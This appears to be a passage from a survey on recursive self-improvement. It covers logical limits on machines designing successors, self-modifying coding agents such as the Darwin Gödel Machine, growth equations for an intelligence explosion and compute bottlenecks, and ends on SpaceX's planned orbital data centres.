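By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Each theory therefore proves at least one statement that the previous one couldn't. Writing down the new axiom is mechanical, so a machine that works with one theory can print the program for a machine that works with the next. If the axioms of *T*₀ are true, so is every axiom added later.

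Each generation gains more than one obscure theorem. In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved that a new axiom of this kind also makes the proofs of some old theorems enormously shorter. But someone who notices the pattern can write a single, fairly simple program that lists the theorems of *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and all the rest, and this program surpasses every machine in the series.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a more general limit. No matter how an agent revises itself, including the part that makes the revisions, it can only solve yes-or-no problems that are computable from the resources available to it. This is a very weak restriction because it ignores time. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory can already compute anything that a more advanced digital computer can. Lu notes that the result sets no upper limit on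 practical improvement.

### Alexander's ordinals

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. His agents do nothing but make true statements forever. He ranks them by ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2.

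Programs can stand for ordinals. A program that outputs nothing stands for 0. A program whose outputs all stand for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of them, so one that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever stands for ω. Naming much larger ordinals requires spotting patterns in the earlier ones, so Alexander considers the ability to name them a plausible test of intelligence. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than all those it can recognise from their programs.

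Suppose a designer knows its offspring's code and knows that the offspring states only truths. The designer can then write a program that outputs every ordinal program the offspring will ever recognise. Because the designer knows the offspring is truthful, it knows that these outputs stand for ordinals, and therefore that the new program stands for a larger ordinal than any the offspring recognises. The designer is therefore at a higher level than its offspring.

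Although ordinals can increase for ever, any decreasing series of them must end. A decreasing series that starts at ω must next reach a finite number, such as a million, and can then take at most a million more steps. It follows that a series of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next can't be endless. This result doesn't depend on accepting ordinals as a measure of intelligence.

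Alexander's result differs from Myhill's in assuming that the designer knows its offspring is truthful. In Myhill's result, a machine working with *T*₀ can build an offspring that improves on it. The machine knows the offspring's code because it wrote that code, but it can't prove that *T*₁ is consistent. Since *T*₁ contains *T*₀, such a proof would also establish the consistency of *T*₀, and Gödel's theorem rules out proving that within *T*₀.

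Myhill's machines could prove more theorems in every generation without rising on Alexander's scale, because adding a true statement about whole numbers to one of the standard theories doesn't raise the ordinals that the theory can recognise.

Alexander argues that a designer who wants intelligent offspring would make sure that the offspring believe no mathematical falsehoods. But a designer can want this without knowing whether it has been achieved. AI developers, for example, have every number in their models but can't prove that all of the models' mathematical statements are true. A builder may not understand the code either, since, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a machine can follow instructions without knowing what they call for. Alexander also describes a way around his theorem, in which two designers each write half of the code and keep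 that half secret from the other.

Because Alexander's agents have unlimited time to think, two machines can have the same level even if one runs a million times faster than the other. He is justified in concluding that an intelligence explosion is not guaranteed. His stronger suggestion, that the theorem may "severely limit" an explosion, depends on a kind of trust that real designers don't have.

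### What a closed program can gain

Another way to define a better machine is as one that contains more information. The usual measure of information is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which is the *K* in Legg and Hutter's formula. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

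Suppose that a program writes a successor, which writes another, and so on, without any input from outside and without any randomness. Anyone can recreate the *n*th descendant from the first program and the number *n*, by running the process until it has produced *n* descendants. Therefore,

*K*(*n*th descendant) ≤ *K*(first program) + log₂ *n* + a small correction.

The correction covers the instruction to run the process and a few bits to mark where the number *n* ends. For a million generations, log₂ *n* is about 20, so the millionth descendant contains at most about 20 more bits than its first ancestor, plus the correction. For a billion generations, log₂ *n* is about 30. Von Neumann's first belief, that a builder must already contain what it builds, is almost exactly right under this definition.

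However, the bound limits information, not ability. A program a few pages long can contain the rules of chess and a method for learning from games against itself. It starts by making random moves and, with enough computation, learns to beat any person, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did in 2017. If the program takes its "random" numbers from a fixed formula, the process is closed and deterministic. The finished network then has millions of adjusted numbers, but its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than the original program's.

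The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this kind of computation called logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program for an object needs to produce it. A closed program can gain much depth while gaining almost no information. Attaching the results of a billion coin tosses to a program adds about a billion bits of information but no ability.

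The bound doesn't apply when the machines take in outside data, since each unpredictable bit of data can add a bit. A gigabyte of new measurements could add up to eight billion bits, 400 million times the 20 bits from a million generations without outside data.

### Models trained on their own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply similar reasoning to language models that train on their own text. If a new model learns to reproduce the old model's output perfectly, it is just as good as the old one. If it learns imperfectly, it changes, but nothing ensures that the changes are improvements.

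The changes can easily be harmful. Suppose a model uses a word once in every thousand words, and its successor learns word frequencies from a thousand words of its output. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In that case, a successor that copies the frequencies will never use the word, and neither will any later generation. Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse.

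A little outside data can prevent it. In the simplest version of Zenil and colleagues' model, each generation mixes a share α of real data into the old model's output, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a thousandth of the original error is left after 999 generations, by which time the share of real data has fallen to 0.1 per cent. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

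The correction can come from a proof checker or a program's test results instead of data, as long as it doesn't depend on the model's own evaluation. AlphaZero improved without human games because the rules of chess determined who had won. A system can therefore be closed in the sense of the information bound and still have an independent check on its results.

Zenil and colleagues say in the paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are "not near without symbolic model synthesis". But they define synthesis to include any system that builds and tests programs, equations or other explicit models, and they write that Fable and Astra, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, already incorporate it. Their argument therefore applies to a model that only imitates itself, and developers are not trying to automate AI research that way.

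### Changing only what one can prove

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in the 2000s, rewrites itself only when it has proved that making the change now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its code, hardware, environment and the reward it is meant to collect. One part of the program acts while another searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite any part of its program, including the proof searcher, and if the axioms are true, every rewrite is an improvement.

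Such proofs are hard to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of an AI programmer that receives a new testing tool. The tool might help or might confuse the language model, and nobody can derive the answer from axioms. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no method can determine, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. A designer needs to recognise only some improvements, so this result matters less than it may appear. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, warns against assuming that every interesting trait of a machine is undecidable, and argues that the theorem usually cited for this doesn't generally apply.

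Even a machine that excelled at finding proofs would have trouble approving a successor as strong as itself. Suppose the machine acts only after proving in a theory *T* that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To show that the successor is safe, it has to prove, for every action, that if *T* proves the action is safe, then the action is safe.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. If *T* proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* already proves *X*. A machine that could prove its successor trustworthy about every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. So a machine can trust its successor only about actions the machine has already checked itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that thinks of new ones.

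A machine can still approve a successor that reasons with a weaker theory. In the series above, *T*₁₀ proves that *T*₉ is consistent, which is enough to trust *T*₉'s proofs of statements such as "this program never does any damage". A machine that starts with *T*₁₀ could approve ten successors in this way, each with a weaker theory than the last, so trust passes from stronger to weaker machines, as it does in Alexander's theorem.

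Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. It applies to machines that require proof. People trust their own future judgement without proving it reliable, and a machine that accepts strong evidence can do the same, but without a guarantee that every change is an improvement.

### Replacing proofs with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built in 2025, keeps the self-modification but replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite this code, but the language model never changes.

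In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent studies the records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score has fallen, because a worse agent may have better descendants. The best agent's ancestry included two such drops in score.

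After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The agents invented better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. These inventions also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent.

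In the most important comparison, the original agent made all the modifications. The gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the agents in the full system had become better at improving agents. But some of the measured progress came from selecting lucky scores. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but almost a third of its gain disappeared on the full benchmark. Newer language models have passed 80 per cent on SWE-bench with simple tools, so replacing the frozen model achieved more than rewriting the code around it.

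Tests can also fail to distinguish a right rule from a wrong one. Lu gives an example with numbers written in binary. The questions "is exactly one of the last two digits a 1?" and "is the third digit from the end a 1?" have the same answers for the inputs 3, 5 and 6. An agent that learned the wrong rule would pass all three tests and then fail on the input 1.

Later systems mostly changed how the search chooses and judges agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several of them.

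- The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the success of all its descendants, because a high scorer may have poor offspring. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice they can only estimate it.
- In a comparison with a newer system called GEA, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.7 per cent, and GEA's fifth-best agent scored 58.3.

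The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang discuss, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at modifying itself, and *Hyperagents* addresses this by letting agents rewrite the procedure that produces the modifications.

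Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that rising scores don't show that the procedure for producing agents has improved, because a fixed procedure can also produce better and better agents for a while. A direct test would be to have an early agent and a late agent each improve the same system with the same amount of computation, then compare the results.

### Definitions, results and assumptions

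| What "better" means | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| More complex and capable of more | Possible above a critical size, by von Neumann's reasoning | New designs can enter the description |
| Proves more theorems | Every generation can improve on the last | The first theory is true, and no machine has to prove its offspring truthful |
| Recognises larger ordinals | The designer outranks its offspring | The designer knows the offspring's code and truthfulness |
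| Solves problems that no available resource could solve before | Impossible | The count of resources includes all outside help |
| Contains more information | At most about log₂ *n* extra bits after *n* generations | No outside data and no randomness |
| Models the world more accurately | No systematic gain from copying its own output | No independent data or tests |
| Earns more expected reward | Every change is an improvement | The axioms are true, and the machine can find the proofs |
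| Scores higher on programming tests | From 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench in 80 rounds | The tests measure the ability that matters |

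## Equations for self-reinforcing growth

The theorems about machines that design machines don't give a growth rate. Researchers who want one start from an equation that relates how fast AI improves to how good it already is. The standard equation is

*dA*/*dt* = *kAʳ*.

*A* is some measure of AI, *dA*/*dt* is its increase per unit of time, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how past progress affects further progress. Doubling *A* multiplies the yearly increase by 2ʳ. If *r* is 0, *A* grows linearly. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the yearly increase rises, but growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, growth is singular, meaning that *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. The table starts at *A* = 1 with *k* = 1 per year.

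| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three curves could pass for the same trend with some measurement error.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In this example, the singularity comes after 1/(*r* − 1) years, by the solution in Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. That is five years at *r* = 1.2, ten at 1.1 and a hundred at 1.01, so a small error in *r* can move the date by decades. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if *r* could lie anywhere around 1, the average wait is infinite, even counting only the cases where a singularity is certain to come.

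Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. The 1960 population model that Thorstad mentions has an *r* of 2 and a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Ord defends such models by arguing that they can fit the data well until they fail. If AI levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, the equation could describe most of the growth correctly and be wrong only near the end.

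### Jones's model of research

Most recent papers derive *r* from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

*dA*/*dt* = *δL*^λ *A*^(1 − β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ describes the stepping-on-toes effect. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. With λ = 0.7, doubling *L* multiplies progress by about 1.6.

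The exponent β describes the fishing-out effect, Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5 and a fixed research staff, each doubling of *A* cuts its growth rate by 29 per cent. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to an exponentially growing population.

AI can break this pattern because better technology provides more researchers. If AI systems do all the research, labour is *L* = *CA*, research compute times efficiency, as in the efficiency explosion described earlier. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

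*dA*/*dt* = *δC*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β).

With *C* fixed, this is the standard equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β, so growth is singular if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.62, but ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71, so the growth rate rises by 15 per cent overall. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, *r* is 0.8 and growth slows.

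Some papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, use *r* for the ratio λ/β instead. This ratio passes 1 at the same point as Ord's *r*, but the two generally differ. In this example the ratio is 1.4, so efficiency doubles 1.4 times whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

Because *A* is efficiency, this is a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that the model may understate the possible growth, since AI systems could also research how to become more intelligent, but that process still needs its own model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that the equation lets quantity replace quality without limit. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

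### Faster than exponential, but not singular

Nothing guarantees that progress depends on a power of *A*. Ord therefore replaces *kAʳ* with any positive function *f*(*A*) and asks when growth is singular. At level *A*, a small gain *dA* takes a time of *dA*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times gives the total time to infinity,

*t** = ∫ *dA*/*f*(*A*),

where the integral runs from the starting level to infinity. Growth is singular exactly when this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition.

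With *f*(*A*) = *A*^1.2, for example, the first doubling takes 0.65 years and each later one takes 87 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

With *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the doublings also keep getting shorter. Starting from *A* = 2, the first three take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 years, and the hundredth takes less than four days. But they shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so *A* never becomes infinite. Growth is still super-exponential, and after five years *A* is about 5 × 10⁴⁴. The difference between this and a singularity would hardly matter to anyone living through it.

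This form could arise if *A* counts AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred it because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Even a slight stepping-on-toes or fishing-out effect would slow growth below this rate, while squaring the logarithm would produce a singularity. In equations where progress is continuous, only a narrow range of functions gives super-exponential growth without a singularity.

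### The time each generation takes

Equations for self-reinforcing growth give different results when they include generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. Developers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help with the next one, so AI capability, *A*, rises in steps. Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and each yearly generation adds *A*². *A* then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. In the continuous version of the same rule, *A* becomes infinite after one year.

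Ord proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite number, so that infinitely many generations fit before some date.
- *A* grows without bound over those generations.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and since each gain is finite, *A* is still finite at that date. If the generation times have a finite total and *A* has no ceiling, *A* passes every level before that total time has elapsed.

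Larger gains per generation can't make growth singular if the generation times add up without limit. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*, growth is extremely fast but not singular, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, growth is singular even if that generation adds only 1/*n* to *A*, and *A* becomes infinite after about a century.

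The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this kind of feedback in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, the doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, as they do in the speed explosion that Chalmers quoted from Yudkowsky. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than 0.25 years, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test new chips.

| Doublings | Year completed, no floor | Year completed, floor of 0.25 years |
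|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.992 | 5 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | Never |

With the floor, speed has doubled nine times by year 5, a 512-fold increase, and then grows exponentially at 16-fold a year.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) also includes money in its equations. In these equations, the cost of computing halves every four years while only the human computer science community works on it, and the rate of decline rises in proportion to the size of the community as AI researchers join. If yearly spending could at first buy AI labour equal to the whole human community, the combined community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff expected the equations to fail before then, but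 thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) makes even fewer assumptions. If each addition to knowledge *W* multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor, speed is *eᵂ* in suitable units. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate equal to their speed, then *dW*/*dt* = *eᵂ*, and starting from *W* = 0 the speed is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Moravec later found that exponential gains in speed weren't necessary to reach infinite speed in a finite time. If the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first and its design time shrinks in proportion, infinitely many generations take only about 1.6 times as long as the first. If it is only *n* times as fast, the total time is infinite.

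In practice, generation times probably can't shrink below some minimum. According to Ord, AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the lithography machines that print advanced chips would take decades. The fastest loops soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones advance too. Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate from a human pace to a machine pace, continue exponentially for a while, and then level off.

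Li and colleagues reach a similar result for Jones's model when new AI systems need a fixed time before they can contribute to research. Even a very short delay prevents a singularity. If λ/β is above 1, the logarithm of *A* is eventually multiplied by λ/β over each period equal to the delay, so growth is still far faster than exponential. With a ratio of 1.386 and a delay of three months, the number of digits in *A* doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that no part of the feedback acts instantly.

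### Adding up the loops

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analyse the feedback without choosing a formula for it. They draw an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce and label the arrow with an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by one per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. If the total is above 1, growth accelerates without any increase in human labour, hardware or other outside inputs. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows.

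Their basic graph has two loops. In one, existing efficiency directly makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, higher efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. Suppose that a one per cent rise in efficiency has these effects:

- It directly raises yearly improvements by 0.5 per cent.
- It raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and each per cent of capability raises yearly improvements by 1.4 per cent.

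The loop through capability contributes 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, and the total is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. In Jones's model with AI labour, the direct loop contributes 1 − β and the loop through AI contributes λ, so the total is Ord's *r*.

Adding the elasticities works only while nothing but efficiency accumulates. If AI also earns money that pays for more chips and data, these accumulate too, and the calculation needs a matrix of elasticities. A feedback loop can also speed up AI research without speeding up the wider economy, because the abilities that help AI find better algorithms may not be the ones most other work requires.

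*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) instead uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, which is λ/β in Jones's model. Hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing this number. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that self-amplification is happening, and it can start while progress still looks ordinary.

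Companies can also have self-amplifying progress together when none has it alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. The pair's reproduction number is then 1.1, which a regulator who checked each company separately would miss.

### Bottlenecks

An elasticity that is high today may fall as AI improves, because other inputs become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that both use compute, where AI helps to improve only one. If the two start out using equal amounts, even reducing one amount to zero would only double overall efficiency. Once the improved process is nine times as efficient as the other, improving it by another one per cent raises overall efficiency by only 0.1 per cent. Growth could accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham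 and colleagues call a growth spurt.

The main dispute is over whether AI researchers could make do without more compute for experiments. The answer depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose labour provides half of the total response to extra research inputs. The loop through AI in the example then contributes 0.35 instead of 0.7, and the total falls from 1.2 to 0.85. If labour and compute are good substitutes, labour's share rises towards 100 per cent as AI labour becomes abundant, and the total recovers towards 1.2. If they are strong complements, like drivers and lorries, labour's share falls towards zero, and the total falls towards 0.5.

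In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They found strong substitutes with their baseline model, but almost perfect complements with an alternative model, because it allowed for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as the leading models grow. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they can, a fixed stock of chips may be enough for fast progress. The data on compute and wages were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each.

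Tadepalli models research in which AI can do some tasks and people have to do the rest, so human labour can be a bottleneck. Efficiency is how much automated work each unit of compute does, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Suppose tasks are done one after another, people still have to do a tenth of the work, and AI does everything else instantly. If all the researchers move to the remaining tenth, it has ten times its former staff and gets done ten times as fast. The whole project then takes a hundredth of the original time, so research can become at most a hundred times faster. Going further requires greater capability, so that AI can take over more of the tasks.

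Capability alone can't produce sustained acceleration either, because automating more tasks spreads the same compute more thinly. Both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines whether growth accelerates. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the result doesn't settle the dispute about experiments.

### What the papers mean by an explosion

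Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case where AI alone is enough to speed up progress. According to Li and colleagues, a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and his co-authors uses "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen within months. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as growth whose rate, with compute and human labour fixed, keeps rising by at least some fixed percentage for each 1 per cent advance in technology.

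The same growth can meet one definition and fail another.

| Growth | Years of advances within months | Self-sustaining acceleration | Software intelligence explosion | Infinite in finite time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential at ten times the human pace | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doublings with a floor of 0.25 years | Yes | Until the floor | No | No |
| *A* log *A* | Eventually | Yes | No | No |
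| *A*^1.2 | Eventually | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chan's definition fits the worry about safety best, since a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. But applying it requires knowing how fast progress would have been without AI.

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" is even less settled. Ord's broad sense covers any AI contribution to building better AI, so by his definition it is already happening. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term.

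The explosion hypothesis is well formalised for efficiency, and for research tasks that AI either can or can't do. For a given equation, we can calculate whether growth is singular or merely accelerating. An explosion of intelligence itself is much less well formalised, because the equations don't specify what *A* measures or how a more intelligent system differs from many copies of a weaker one.

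Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to fill this gap by defining capability as a weighted average of improvements on chosen benchmarks. An increasing rescaling of the individual test losses can change their elasticity, although they claim it cannot. For example, if capability grows exponentially, its elasticity is 1, but the elasticity of its logarithm is 0. Their definition makes the hypothesis testable for a particular set of tests, but different tests or scales could give a different answer.

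### Why a finite record can't settle it

Whether growth is singular depends on *f*(*A*) at every level up to infinity, and nobody can observe more than a finite part of it. Suppose *A* follows the *r* = 1.2 curve from 1 to 1,000, which takes 3.7 years. At least two futures are consistent with that record. If the pattern continues, *A* becomes infinite at year 5. If the growth rate stops rising once *A* reaches 1,000, *A* grows exponentially from then on and is about 148,000 at year 5.

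The opposite mistake is also possible. On the *r* = 0.8 curve, *A* takes about 15 years to reach 1,000, and its growth rate falls throughout. If a new method then raised the exponent to 1.2, *A* would become infinite about 20 years later.

Rising growth rates don't guarantee a singularity either. If AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the one after, this would be a sign of a coming singularity in many economic models. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be super-exponential without ever reaching infinity in finite time. Liu and colleagues also warn that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that the cost of testing new systems may rise.

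Even distinguishing acceleration from ordinary exponential growth can take too long. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the initial rate and knows exactly how much acceleration to look for. In their illustration, the observer needs 130 improvements of 1 per cent each to keep the chance of error to 5 per cent, which leaves about ten months on average before the singularity. If each improvement doubles efficiency, nine improvements are enough, but they take 17 months on average and leave less than two months. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough.

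Measured elasticities are still useful evidence about the next few generations. Ord recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

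## Factories that build computers

A planet-sized computer would need millions of times as many chips as the world has now, and the power plants to run them. Building all this at a constant rate, even a very high one, would take more than a hundred thousand years. If factories and robots could build more factories and robots, it might take decades. This connects the size hypothesis to the explosion hypothesis, because AI able to run such an industry is the most plausible route to a machine that large.

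### SpaceX's satellites

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives their altitude as 500 to 2,000 kilometres and quotes SpaceX's description of the system as the "first step" towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power.

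The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for one million orbital data centers on 25 November. According to Smith (2026), *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX must deploy one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from such deadlines. Astronomers objected that the satellites would spoil the night sky, and others worried about collisions and about how old satellites burning up would affect the atmosphere. The FCC replied that astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction.

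The first design, AI1, has a wingspan of 70 metres and supplies its computers with an average of 120 kilowatts, according to SpaceX. A million of them would supply 120 gigawatts, about 120 times as much as SpaceX's data centres in and around Memphis use. The Earth receives 1.4 million times as much power from sunlight as these million machines would supply, and the Sun emits about three thousand trillion times as much, so building them would be a very small first step.

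According to its prospectus, SpaceX plans to start deploying the satellites as early as 2028 and eventually to add 100 gigawatts a year. Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, has a long-term goal of one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing hardware a year. Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers* reports that Musk sees a path to launching a terawatt a year from Earth. In the prospectus, however, SpaceX links growth on that scale to a base on the Moon and warns investors that the timeline for even the 100 gigawatts may be impossible to determine.

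### Launch, heat and repair

SpaceX calculates that adding 100 gigawatts a year would require launching about a million tonnes a year. All the world's rockets launched about 3,000 tonnes in 2025, according to a statement by Musk in Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquires xAI*.

A million tonnes is also optimistic, because it would require satellites with more than 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, and AI1 has 70. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that each extra $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications leaves $25 less per kilogram for building and launching, which implies 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or 25 kilowatts per tonne. SpaceX designed the current version of its Starship rocket to carry 100 tonnes.

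| Computing power per tonne | Mass for 100 gigawatts | Starship launches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts (prospectus) | 1 million tonnes | 10,000 |
| 70 kilowatts (AI1) | 1.4 million tonnes | 14,300 |
| 25 kilowatts (*Orbital Data Centers*) | 4 million tonnes | 40,000 |

Even the lowest figure is 27 launches a day. A terawatt a year would need a launch about every five minutes.

In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate that launch now costs roughly $1,500 per kilogram. At that price, launching a million tonnes would cost $1.5 trillion, or 80 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. They estimate that if launch cost about $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth, and that at about $50 it would be cheaper than any source on Earth. SpaceX aims to cut launch costs by at least 99 per cent from a historical average of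 $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. If Starship stays on schedule, Parrack and Moorhouse expect orbital data centres to compete on cost within three to five years, but they doubt that these will provide a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030.

The engineers in Goldman (2026), *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, are mostly more pessimistic. Jeff Thornburg, who led development of SpaceX's Raptor engine, called using solar power in orbit "a no-brainer" but didn't expect mass production until after 2030. Boon Ooi of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute estimated that generating a gigawatt would take about a square kilometre of solar panels, which he considered very heavy and expensive to launch. His estimate is too low, because a square kilometre in orbit receives only 1.36 gigawatts of sunlight, and panels that convert 30 per cent of it would have to cover about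 2.4 square kilometres.

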